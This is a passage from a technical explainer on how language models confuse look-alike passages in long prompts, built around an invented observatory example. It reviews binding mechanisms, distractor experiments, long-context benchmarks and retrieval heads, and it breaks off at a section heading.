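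Reflexive retrieval is useful because the model reads left to right. In the passage "Moe founded the Halden Observatory", the model's representation of "Moe" can't include anything about Halden, which comes later, so a search for a founder marked "Halden" fails. But its representation of "Halden" can include a pointer back to "Moe". When the question mentions Halden, the model retrieves that pointer from the earlier "Halden" and follows it to "Moe".

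In an ordinary prompt, all three methods give the same name, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. The researchers therefore built pairs of prompts on which the methods give different names. The table below adapts their design to an example about observatories.

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Donor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halden – Moe | Harlow – Moe |
| 2 | Harlow – Lang | Halden – Reed |
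| 3 | Selby – Reed | Selby – Lang |
| 4 | Morden – Quist | Morden – Quist |
| Question | Who founded Morden? | Who founded Halden? |

They ran the donor prompt, saved the vector at its last token just before the layer where the model fetches the answer, and put that vector into the original prompt's run at the same point. The name that comes out identifies the method:

- "Lang" means that the vector carried a place. Halden is second in the donor prompt, and the founder in second place in the original is Lang.
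- "Moe" means that it carried the name "Halden", which goes with Moe in the original.
- "Reed" means that it carried a pointer to Reed, the donor prompt's answer.
- "Quist" means that the insertion had no effect.

The model might also have answered "Reed" because it had already fetched the answer and the saved vector contained it. To check, the researchers used donor prompts whose answer appeared nowhere in the original prompt. The model did not produce that answer when they inserted the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they inserted it one layer later. At the usual layer, the vector therefore held only a pointer to the answer, which was missing from the original prompt.

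### How the mixture shifts as the list grows

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups of entities, a group's position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the correct one, which suggests that the models can locate the correct group to within a few positions.

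In two of the models, the researchers varied the list from 3 groups to 20. Position stayed reliable at both ends of the list but became less reliable in the middle with each increase. They then padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences to make every prompt equally long. The pattern hardly changed, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text.

In the middle of the list, the model relies mainly on the other two methods. It uses mostly lexical retrieval when the answer comes last in the sentence, as in "The Halden Observatory was founded by Moe", and mostly reflexive retrieval when the answer comes first. The results held when the researchers drew each sentence's phrasing at random from 12 variants, so the model can tie names to passages this way even when the passages don't all share one template.

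A simple formula reproduces the mixture. It gives every group $i$ in the list a score:

$$
Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}
$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three methods point to. Place adds a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also gain, and the curve is wider in the middle of the list. The other two methods each raise a single group. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Agreement between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities averaged 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A version that used only place and pointed at exactly one group reached 0.44, worse than the 0.5 from treating all groups as equally likely.

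The formula also suggests when a look-alike is likely to mislead the model. In this example, there are five passages, and the Halden sentence is in the third. The answer comes last in each sentence, so the reflexive term can be left out. The example uses the invented values $w_{\text{pos}}=10$, $\sigma=1$ and $w_{\text{lex}}=2$. The positional term always points to the third passage.

| The name "Halden" leads to | Probability of "Moe" | Probability of "Lang" |
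|---|---|---|
| the Halden sentence, with Harlow fourth | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| the Harlow sentence, standing fourth | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| the Harlow sentence, standing fifth | 0.59 | 0.14 |

If the model mistakes Harlow for Halden, it answers "Lang" when the Harlow sentence is next to the evidence, but not when that sentence is one place further away. The effect may be stronger in real models, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that lexical retrieval has more influence when it points close to the position indicated by the model's positional mechanism. With these weights, moving a passage by one position could be enough to remove the error.

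The mechanisms should produce different wrong names. Suppose the prompt lists many observatories, with Selby next to Halden and Harlow far from both.

| What ties the founder to Halden | How it fails | Expected wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of repeated names | The right founder is mentioned twice | A founder mentioned once |
| A binding label | Two labels are nearly the same | The founder of the pair with the similar label |
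| Place in the list | The place is blurred | Selby's founder |
| The name "Halden" | It matches a similar name | Harlow's founder, "Lang" |
| A pointer to "Moe" | The question picks up the pointer at a similar name | Harlow's founder, "Lang" |

These are predictions from the mechanisms, and the papers that studied those mechanisms did not use look-alike names. The two-sentence prompt cannot distinguish the failures, because every row that applies leads to "Lang", but a longer list can. A wrong name from a neighbouring passage about a quite different observatory suggests that the model mixed up the positions of the passages, while one from a distant passage about an observatory with a similar name suggests that it confused the names.

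When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the name and the pointer refer to something absent from the prompt, the model relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the correct position. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found the same imprecision in CodeLlama-13B, where an intervention raised the probability of all objects near the target, with an effect that faded with distance.

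Longer text also weakens the ties between names and their passages. In one small Gemma model, lexical retrieval lost influence when filler sentences were added between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. At the greatest length, place information had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Evidence passages that come early in a long prompt, but not first, are therefore especially vulnerable to mix-ups.

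### Similar keys, and links the model does not use

The mixture also depends on how a model represents position. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the donor-prompt test on 22 open models. In the 13 that apply RoPE uniformly in every layer, place was the most common of the three methods. In the nine that treat position differently across layers, such as Gemma-3 and Gemma-4, the name or the pointer was the most common. In Qwen3-8B, which applies RoPE uniformly, place accounted for 29% of cases, the name for 19% and the pointer for 13%. Another 35% fitted none of the three.

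They then tested what happens when keys look alike. Among these studies, this is the closest published experiment to Halden and Harlow. Each prompt hid four numbers in a long text, each with a key of four hyphenated words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", and the model had to give the number for one key. All the keys shared between zero and three of their four words. The table gives accuracy in percent at 16,000 tokens for two models of 665 million parameters with matched training. Guessing among the four numbers would score 25%.

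| Words shared by all keys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | 97.0 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 70.8 |
| RoPE only in layers that see nearby text | 88.2 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 52.6 |

The sentence around each key was the same in all conditions, so matching the template alone cannot explain why errors rise with the number of shared words. Some part of each model compares the keys, and it does so less reliably when they overlap. At 32,000 tokens, 76 to 94% of the uniform model's errors and 82 to 94% of the mixed model's were numbers belonging to another key, the same kind of error as "Lang".

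Enouen and Galhotra attribute the mixed model's larger losses to its greater reliance on names. This is plausible, but they compared only a few small models. A third model, which used RoPE throughout but limited some layers to nearby text, relied on names about as much as the uniform model and still did worse on similar keys. In roughly half of its errors at 32,000 tokens, it gave none of the four numbers, mostly because it had started repeating itself.

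A model that gives the wrong name may still have formed the right link. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists of eight entities, each with an assigned task, and asked for one entity's task. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to recover the right task. On the questions a model got wrong, the probe's median accuracy was 0.29 and its best was 0.65, against 0.125 for random guessing. The right link was therefore still readable in a minority of the errors in most models and in a majority in a few.

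The researchers also shifted the models' internal vectors towards the probe's prediction, without using the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, but between 3 and 36% of the answers that had been correct became wrong. The Halden error could therefore mean either that the model never tied Moe to Halden, or that it did but the heads that wrote the answer did not use the link. The output would be the same in both cases.

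### What the words around a name contribute

All these experiments concern which name the model selects. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task, copying the only person's name in a short prompt. They asked which layers do the copying and what the surrounding words contribute. They used the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and put 100 names of famous people into five templates. One template reads "Here is a fact: {entity} is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name.

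To find which layers matter, one experiment let the final token read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. Windows in the first half of the model never produced the right person. In the second half, success peaked around layer 20, fell sharply around layer 24 and rose again near the end. The opposite test, which blocked attention to the name in one window at a time, pointed to the same two groups of layers. Blocking did the most damage just past the middle of the model and in the last layers, and very little around layer 24. The window results cover four templates and only one-token names. They exclude names that the model already got wrong when the surrounding words could not attend to them.

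Their method cuts attention to a token by setting its weight to zero after the softmax. In the earlier example with "Moe", "Lang" and "Question", removing "Lang" before the softmax would share its weight among the others and raise "Moe" from 0.705 to 0.953, so any change in the answer might come from the stronger attention to "Moe". Setting the weight to zero after the softmax keeps "Moe" at 0.705 and removes only what the head would have read from "Lang".

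He et al. stopped the surrounding tokens from attending to the name but let the final token attend to it. In almost half the cases, the model then named the right person in a different form, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". This resembles the split that Feucht et al. found between copying a token and copying a concept.

Two templates did worse, producing many answers that were the wrong name or not a name. One was the friend template, and the other read "Among apple, mouse, {entity}, and flute, exactly one item is a person's name", where the model answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". In both, the final token's attention to the name dropped sharply in the late layers, while in the other three templates it barely changed. Restoring that attention to its previous values made almost all the answers name the right person again. In these cases, the surrounding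 tokens stop attending to the name, which causes the late layers to attend to it less and the answer to go wrong.

The surrounding tokens mainly help the final token find the name, and mostly do not hold the name. When only the final token lost access to the name, almost every answer was wrong. Adding an accurate description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" helped in some cases, but a wrong description or "a human" did not. The surrounding tokens need little access to the name to guide the final token. Letting them attend to the name in only layers 5 and 6 restored much of the exact copying in both weak templates.

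In the Halden prompt, such guidance could come from the tokens after "Moe", including the words of the question. If those tokens attended only weakly to "Moe", the late layers might attend less to it too, and "Lang" would be an obvious replacement. He and colleagues did not test this. They studied one model on prompts of a few lines, none of which contained a competing passage or a second person's name, so the wrong names in the friend template cannot have been copied from a competing name. The names in their prompts were also famous, so the model could supply "George" for "Orwell", but it has no stored first name for an invented founder like Moe.

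## Building look-alike passages to see which match causes the error

A matching phrase, two similar key names or an imprecisely tracked position in a list can each lead a model to answer "Lang". To find which one caused the error, an investigator can change one kind of resemblance at a time in the original prompt and see when the wrong name goes away.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang built look-alike passages by adding a sentence to the end of paragraphs from SQuAD, a test with questions about Wikipedia text. To write each sentence, they replaced the question's names and numbers with similar ones, invented an answer of the right type and had people correct the grammar. For a question about a Super Bowl quarterback, the added sentence named a different quarterback in a "Champ Bowl". The average score of 16 published systems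 fell from 75% to 36%. The method predates today's language models but still works for writing a competing passage in the same format.

### What has to stay the same

Deleting the Harlow sentence is the obvious first test, but it also shortens the prompt, and with long prompts these two effects need to be separated. Ghaffari and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, questions that required two documents. The model saw either a whole collection or only the 16 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the question. Up to 32,000 tokens, it did about equally well with both versions. At 512,000 tokens, on questions whose evidence was all in the 16 documents, it got 71% right with the short version and 60% with the long one. The short version had fewer rivals and far less text, so the gain could come from either.

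It is better to replace the look-alike with another passage that has the same number of tokens, in the same place. The investigator should count the tokens in both passages with the model's own tokenizer and pad the shorter one.

A document's position can matter as much as its wording. In another test, Ghaffari and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from 2025, 40 real questions with 20 documents each. It answered 52.5% correctly when the document with the answer came first and 32.5 to 40% when it came anywhere else. With that document kept first, accuracy was 55% with both 10 and 30 documents. Forty questions is a small sample, but if an edit also moved the evidence, a gap of that size could easily be mistaken for the effect of a look-alike.

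The replacement passage should also contain an answer of the same type, preferably the same name. If it contains no surname, the error may disappear just because "Lang" is no longer in the prompt.

Two other preferences can disguise themselves as a match. The model may like one name better than the other, or it may favour whichever sentence comes later. Running each test in both orders, and again with the founders exchanged, cancels both. Suppose that the model favours the correct founder by 0.6 in logit difference, "Moe" over "Lang" by 0.3 whatever the question, and the later sentence by 0.5, and that these simply add up:

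| Founder of Halden in the prompt | Place of the Halden sentence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Moe | first | 0.4 |
| Moe | second | 1.4 |
| Lang | first | −0.2 |
| Lang | second | 0.8 |

Only the third prompt produces a wrong name. The model does tell Halden from Harlow, by an average of 0.6 across the four prompts, but someone who had seen only the third might conclude that it can't. When a company hosting a model doesn't return token probabilities, the investigator has to count wrong answers over many prompts instead.

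The test also needs enough prompts to catch the error. If an error occurs in 10% of prompts, a set of ten will contain no error about a third of the time, and a set of 30 about 4% of the time. Ghaffari and colleagues hid one fact and several decoys in the same phrasing among sentences from a novel, then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for the fact. It was right in all ten trials with 100 sentences and in eight of ten with 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. All six wrong answers were decoys, which is much more informative than the drop from ten to eight, because a model that fails 20% of the time would still get ten out of ten in about one set in nine.

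### One change at a time

Each version below changes one sentence of the original two-sentence prompt and keeps that sentence at seven words. The last column counts the words that match the cue, as in the earlier table of rivals.

| What changes | The changed sentence | Words agreeing (Moe, Lang) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting pair) | The Harlow Observatory was founded by Lang | 6, 4 |
| The rival's key name | The Zurich Observatory was founded by Lang | 6, 4 |
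| The kind of place | The Harlow Bakery was founded by Lang | 6, 3 |
| The relation | The Harlow Observatory was painted by Lang | 6, 1 |
| The rival's wording | The Harlow Observatory's creator was named Lang | 6, 0 |
| Everything but the name | The weather in June greatly surprised Lang | 6, 0 |
| The evidence's wording | The Halden Observatory's creator was named Moe | 0, 4 |
| The rival's key name, to the one in the question | The Halden Observatory was founded by Lang | 6, 6 |

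The most useful comparison is between the starting pair and the version with the rival reworded, because only the starting pair gives a copying head a phrase to follow to "Lang". If the model still answers "Lang" after the rewording, it has probably mixed up the two observatories.

The Zurich version tests whether some part of the model compares the key names. If errors stay just as common with Zurich, they could come from the phrase or from a mix-up about the order of the sentences. Swapping the sentences or adding others between them should help distinguish these causes.

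The painted version is harder to interpret because it cuts the phrase match to the single word "by" but is also no longer about founding, so even a model that works from meaning has less reason to choose Lang. The bakery version has the same problem to a lesser degree, since changing the place also shortens the match by a word. Neither version is enough to support a conclusion on its own. The sentence about the weather shows how often the model says "Lang" just because the name is in the passage.

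Rewording the evidence gives the strongest test of phrase copying. "Lang" is now the only name that follows "Observatory was founded by", while the text still says that Moe created the Halden Observatory. A model that relies on the phrase at all should fail more often here than on the starting pair. If it does not, phrase copying probably does not cause its errors on the easier versions.

In a real prompt with dozens of passages, the investigator should first edit only the passage that supplied the wrong name. If that changes nothing, they should edit every passage that shares its template, since several weak matches can together cause the error.

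### Three hundred records, four kinds of rival

In the closest published experiment to this design, Ghaffari and colleagues asked a model to find a fictional character's castle among 300 records. Each prompt was about 20,000 tokens long. The researchers padded each rival record to a fixed number of words and placed the correct record equally often at the beginning, middle and end. They asked each question once with each of the four kinds of rival, so they could compare results on the same question. The model had to return the answer and the number of the record that supported it.

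The table gives the counterpart of each kind in the Halden example, with the share of correct answers. Name overlap is the average share of three-letter sequences that a rival's name has in common with the correct name.

| Rival records | Counterpart in the Halden example | Name overlap | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated filler | The brass kettle has a small dent | 0.004 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
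| Same domain, different attribute | The Harlow Observatory stands on a hill | 0.005 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Same format, different entity | The Harlow Observatory was founded by Lang | 0.010 | 0.889 | 0.967 |
| Same format, shared surname | The East Halden Observatory was founded by Lang | 0.317 | 1.000 | 0.983 |

Both spring 2025 models did worst with same-format rivals whose names were clearly different. For Claude, this drop of 11 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 22) was the only statistically significant one. GPT-4.1's drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

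Claude's result rests on very few answers. Of its 240 calls, 85 failed because of rate limits and timeouts, which left 36 usable answers with same-format rivals, so a score of 0.889 means four were wrong. Ghaffari and colleagues warn that the successful calls may underrepresent the hardest prompts. They also tested Gemma 3 (12B), but its provider rejected 96% of the calls, and its score of roughly 0.85 with same-format rivals comes from about 16 answers.

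A model that followed the phrase alone would have had 300 equally good matches and would have found the right castle about once in 300 attempts. Claude found it in 32 of 36. So the character's name was guiding the choice nearly all the time, and any copying from the wrong record was an occasional lapse. A simple way to express this is to suppose that a model ignores the key name in a fraction $f$ of prompts and then picks at random among the evidence and $k$ same-format rivals:

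$$
\text{accuracy}=1-f\,\frac{k}{k+1}
$$

With 299 rivals, nearly every lapse produces a wrong answer, so Claude's lapse rate would be about 11%. With one rival, half of the lapses would produce the right name by luck, so a 10% error rate on the two-sentence Halden prompt would mean that the model ignored the key name in 20% of cases. This is a good reason to include more than one rival in a test.

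The cited record numbers can help explain a wrong answer. Claude cited the right record as often as it gave the right answer, in 0.889 of cases, so its mistakes look like reading from the wrong record. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, even when its answer was wrong. Ghaffari and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4.1 finding the evidence and then failing to use it. But a citation doesn't prove which record the answer came from, because the model generates it as text and may do so through a separate lookup. Citations are still easy to request and can guide the investigation. In the Halden case, a "Lang" answer that cites the Halden sentence should be investigated differently from one that cites the Harlow sentence.

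Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that shared structure does more damage than shared names, but the table supports only a weaker claim. The records with a shared surname also had the same template, so that condition combines both kinds of overlap, and models did no worse on it than with shared structure alone. Even the apparent recovery is uncertain. If Claude had found the two kinds of prompt equally hard, all four of its errors would have fallen among the same-format prompts about 7% of the time by chance (a rough figure that ignores the pairing of questions).

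The comparison with filler also cannot separate the effects of the matching template and the 299 wrong answers of the right type. Same-format rivals introduced both at once, because neither the filler nor the records about other attributes gave another character's castle. A fifth condition that gave other characters' castles in varied wording would have separated them, as the "creator was named Lang" sentence does in the Halden set.

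The characters were also famous, so a model may have learned in training that Stannis Baratheon's castle is Dragonstone, which would help it in every condition. Invented names such as Halden avoid this.

### When the prompt has no right answer

Ghaffari and colleagues then counted how many decoys it takes to mislead a model. They gave Gemma-3-4B a sentence stating a secret code among 50 other sentences and asked for the code. Some of the 50 were decoys, worded exactly like that sentence except for the number. They ran 15 trials for each decoy count.

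| Decoys among the 50 sentences | Accuracy | Correct out of 15 | Accuracy from guessing, 1/(k+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.02 |

The fall is steep after one or two decoys, and Ghaffari and colleagues say that a few confusable sentences cause most of the damage. They connect this to their theorem, under which more strong rivals make it more likely that at least one of them will outscore the evidence.

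But these decoys have the same key as the evidence sentence, so the question had no determinable answer. The researchers knew which sentence they had written as the evidence, but nothing in the model's input identified it.

With $k$ decoys there are $k+1$ sentences that differ only in a random number. If the evidence is equally likely to be in any of their positions, each number has a probability of $1/(k+1)$ of being the one the researchers intended, which is the guessing rate. No model that gives a single number can beat this rate on average, whether it picks the first, the last or one at random, and however good its attention is.

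The results fit that rate. Over the eight settings with at least one decoy, Gemma was right 26 times in 120 trials. Guessing would give 21.5 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.8. It would also produce a steep drop followed by a low plateau, because that is the shape of $1/(k+1)$. In some of the failures the model listed several candidate codes, which is a sensible reply to a prompt that contradicts itself.

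The same paper includes a version with a right answer. When the decoys had a different label, such as "backup code", Gemma made no errors with 20, 50 or 100 decoys. When the decoys differed from the evidence only in the number, accuracy was 0.00, 0.07 and 0.00 at the same three counts, again about what guessing would produce. The different label was enough for a model with only 4 billion parameters to find the right sentence in a short text.

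Before running a test passage, the investigator should therefore check whether a careful reader who has only the prompt could name the founder. A passage with a same-key rival fails this check, so it tests which of two conflicting sources a model prefers and whether it mentions the contradiction. A passage with a same-format rival passes, so a reply of "Lang" is a real mistake that wrong copying could explain. Combining the two kinds of passage in one score makes wrong copying look worse than it is.

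With same-key rivals, the best possible average score is $1/(k+1)$. With same-format rivals, a model that follows the phrase and ignores the key name also scores $1/(k+1)$, but a model can do much better, as Claude did.

### Rivals that share words with the question

A model can also choose a look-alike over the real evidence when the evidence has little wording in common with the question. The usual long-context test hides a sentence in a long text and asks about it in much the same words, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a test that removes this overlap. For example, one hidden sentence says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

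In early 2025, most of the 12 models that Modarressi and colleagues tested scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best at the time, fell from 99% to 70%. Small open models still struggled in late 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Using the question to adjust how the models encode position raised Qwen2.5-7B to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, but helped Qwen3-4B less.

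Modarressi and colleagues also added distractors that share words with the question while the evidence does not, and scores fell further. The Halden prompt can be adapted to show why. Suppose the question is "Which founder has been to Norway?" and the passages are:

```
Moe lived next door to the Oslo Opera House.
Lang had read a book about Norway.
```

The answer is Moe, because Oslo is in Norway. But the word "Norway" appears only next to Lang, so a head that matches the question's words literally will favor Lang and get no match from the evidence for Moe.

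This is the same reversal as in the version that rewords the Halden evidence. That version requires the model to recognise only that "creator" and "founder" mean the same thing, while this one also requires a fact about geography. An investigator testing phrase copying should use the kind that requires only the synonym, since a wrong answer to the other could just mean that the model didn't make the geographical connection. That risk is probably small for larger models and a place as familiar as Oslo.

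In real collections, this situation arises whenever the right document uses different words from the question. If the page on Halden says that Moe "established the station" and the page on Harlow has a section headed "Who founded the observatory?", the wrong page matches the question's wording better. Adding that wording to the Halden page without changing its facts is a quick way to test whether the mismatch caused the error.

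### Competition among passages from a retriever

The sentences so far are artificial, and passages from a real retriever resemble each other less neatly. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured how much retrieved passages compete when their number and length are fixed, in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They used SQuAD questions with 20 passages of 50 words each, one of which contained the answer.

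In the hard condition, the other 19 passages were the ones BM25 ranked highest for the question. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. In the control condition, the researchers kept four of these passages and replaced the other 15 with low-ranked ones from the same collection. They removed any passage that contained the right answer, so a model could not find it in the wrong place.

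The experiments used two small models, Phi-2 (2023) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024). Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, apart from trivial differences. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Passages in the prompt | Phi-2, exact match | Phi-2, F1 | Qwen2.5, exact match | Qwen2.5, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 52.5 | 0.704 | 51.5 | 0.683 |
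| Evidence and 19 high-ranked | 24.5 | 0.459 | 22.0 | 0.387 |
| Evidence, 4 high-ranked and 15 low-ranked | 30.5 | 0.516 | 26.5 | 0.455 |

Replacing the strong competitors helped both models, although Qwen's gain in exact match could be due to chance. The two 20-passage conditions have nearly the same length, so the gain must come from the passages' content. Liu makes the same distinction between competition and length.

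However, the gain recovered only 15 to 23% of what the models had lost when the other passages were added. The rest of the loss may be due to the longer prompt or to the four strong competitors that remained. The design can't separate these two explanations because it has no condition with only low-ranked passages, so a study that reuses it should add one.

The result also depended on passage length. With 80-word passages, Qwen's gain in exact match fell to zero and its gain in F1 fell from 0.068 to 0.020. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer passages keep more of the text around the answer, which makes the right passage easier to identify. This would matter for the Halden error, because a founder's sentence cut out of its page loses the surrounding mentions of Halden. Retrieval systems that split documents into short pieces would then make look-alike passages harder to tell apart.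 This is easy to check by restoring the neighbouring sentences to the evidence passage and adding the same amount of text to the rival.

*UNREAL* (2026) found the same direction of effect on NoLiMa. With the evidence always in the prompt, passages chosen by a retriever did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the number grew. Again, the harmful passages were probably closer to the question in topic, wording and kind of answer at the same time. Such comparisons establish that similar passages compete, but they can't show which similarity matters, as the edited sentences in the Halden set can.

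### How current models do on near-identical items

Most of these experiments used models that are small or more than a year old. The best current models make far fewer mistakes, at least on one well-known test. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long invented conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. It must then retrieve one particular instance, such as the third of several poems on one subject, as LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains. On a version with two such items in 128,000 tokens, the page lists GPT-5, from August 2025, at 95.2% and the next model, MiniMax M1 40K, at 76.1%.

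The harder version has eight near-identical items in much longer conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, both from September 2026, give these scores:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

Meta's page does not give the number of items, but its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are identical to OpenAI's for eight items, so both companies very likely used the same version. At each company, one model generation removed most of the errors. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the successor OpenAI has since released.

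These scores don't carry over directly to Halden and Harlow. In MRCR the requests are the same, and the question identifies the right one by its position in the sequence, so the rivals are closer to same-key rivals. A model can track positions well and still confuse two similar names, or tell the names apart and lose track of positions.

OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any reasoning effort. A model that reasons before answering can write out the candidate passages and compare their names, so it does not depend on a single lookup at the final "by". The investigator should run the Halden versions on such a model both with reasoning and with as little as the provider allows. If "Lang" appears only in the runs with the least reasoning, the model can tell the two observatories apart when it can write out a comparison, and the investigator should look for the fault in the lookup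 at "by".

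## Finding the heads that copy the answer

If the test passages suggest that the fault is in the lookup at the final "by", the investigator has to find the heads that do the lookup. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, has 1,024 heads, and most of them have nothing to do with copying names. Researchers have published several scores for identifying the heads that copy names. They designed these scores to explain correct answers, so each needs some adapting to help explain a wrong one.

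### The needle test and the retrieval score

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "retrieval head". The researchers used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The researchers checked by hand that the models could not answer from memory.

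While the model writes its answer, the method records which token each head attends to most. A head gets credit for a written token if that token occurs in the needle and the head's strongest attention falls on it there. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied in this way, then

$$
\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}
$$

Suppose the Halden sentence is the needle and the model answers the question correctly by writing out the whole sentence. One head's strongest attention might go as follows.

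| Word the model writes | Where the head attends most | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The | the first token of the prompt | no |
| Halden | "Halden" in the question | no |
| Observatory | "Observatory" in the Halden sentence | yes |
| was | "was" in the Halden sentence | yes |
| founded | "founded" in the Halden sentence | yes |
| by | "by" in the Halden sentence | yes |
| Moe | "Lang" in the Harlow sentence | no |

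The head gets credit for four of the seven tokens, so its score is 0.57.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions for the needle. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. A head can pass this low threshold by copying slightly more than one token in ten in every test, or the entire needle in slightly more than one test in ten. Wu and colleagues therefore also counted how often a head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to 80,000-token texts, 12 heads did so in every test.

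In models from four families, only about 3 to 6% of heads passed the threshold, which the paper summarizes as fewer than 5%. Between 45 and 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. The invented head in the table would therefore be among the highest-scoring heads in a real model, even though it attends to "Lang" at the one word that decides the answer.

The heads also exist before a model is trained on long texts. Head scores in the original Llama-2-7B, built for 4,000 tokens, correlate at 0.84 with those in the 80,000-token version, and the correlation between a Qwen model and its chat version is 0.87. Extending a model's context seems to give the same heads more text to search, and a list of heads made on a base model should still be useful for models fine-tuned from it.

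### What happened without them

To test whether the heads matter, Wu and colleagues masked them, which removes their contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual. The 80,000-token Llama model scored 63.6 on the needle test with its top 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were masked. Masking about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of the total, brought the score below 50 in all three models tested.

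The heads also mattered for ordinary documents. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 had an F1 score of about 56 on questions about recent news articles. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered this to 47.5, and masking 100 lowered it to 32.3. Masking equal numbers of random heads made almost no difference.

The wrong answers fell into three kinds. In incomplete retrieval, the model gave only part of the needle, for example mentioning Dolores Park on a sunny day but leaving out the sandwich. In hallucination, it made something up, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge, while the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the prompt. In wrong extraction, it answered with material from another part of the haystack.

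Masking a few of the strongest heads led to incomplete answers, and masking more led to hallucinations. Wrong extraction, the failure that resembles the Halden error, happened with no heads masked. Wu and colleagues describe the retrieval heads in those cases as active but focused on the wrong sentences. They don't say how often this happened, and there are few chances for it in a haystack of unrelated text.

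A wrong answer can give a rough idea of what failed before anyone inspects the model's internals. A founder who appears in neither passage suggests that the retrieval heads retrieved nothing. "Lang" suggests that they were working but read from the wrong sentence, in which case masking them would probably not bring back "Moe".

### How they differ from induction heads

When the model answers with only a name, an induction head has no matching phrase to follow to either founder. A retrieval head can still find "Moe" because its attention depends on what the question asks for. The tests differ accordingly. The prefix-matching score uses repeated random tokens, while the retrieval score measures only whether the head attended to the token that the model then wrote, regardless of where the needle was or what came before it.

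An induction head can get a high retrieval score without using the question. Once the model has begun to repeat the needle, the head can find the next word by matching the one just written. Suppose the model is repeating the ten words "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", and "eat", "sandwich", "Dolores", "Park" and "sunny" appear nowhere else in the text. A head that matches a single token would find the word after each of these five and score 0.5.

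The question matters most at the first word of the answer, where the model selects a sentence to copy from. For a wrong-passage error, the investigator should therefore credit heads only at the first token where the correct and wrong names differ.

### Whether the question leads to the right passage

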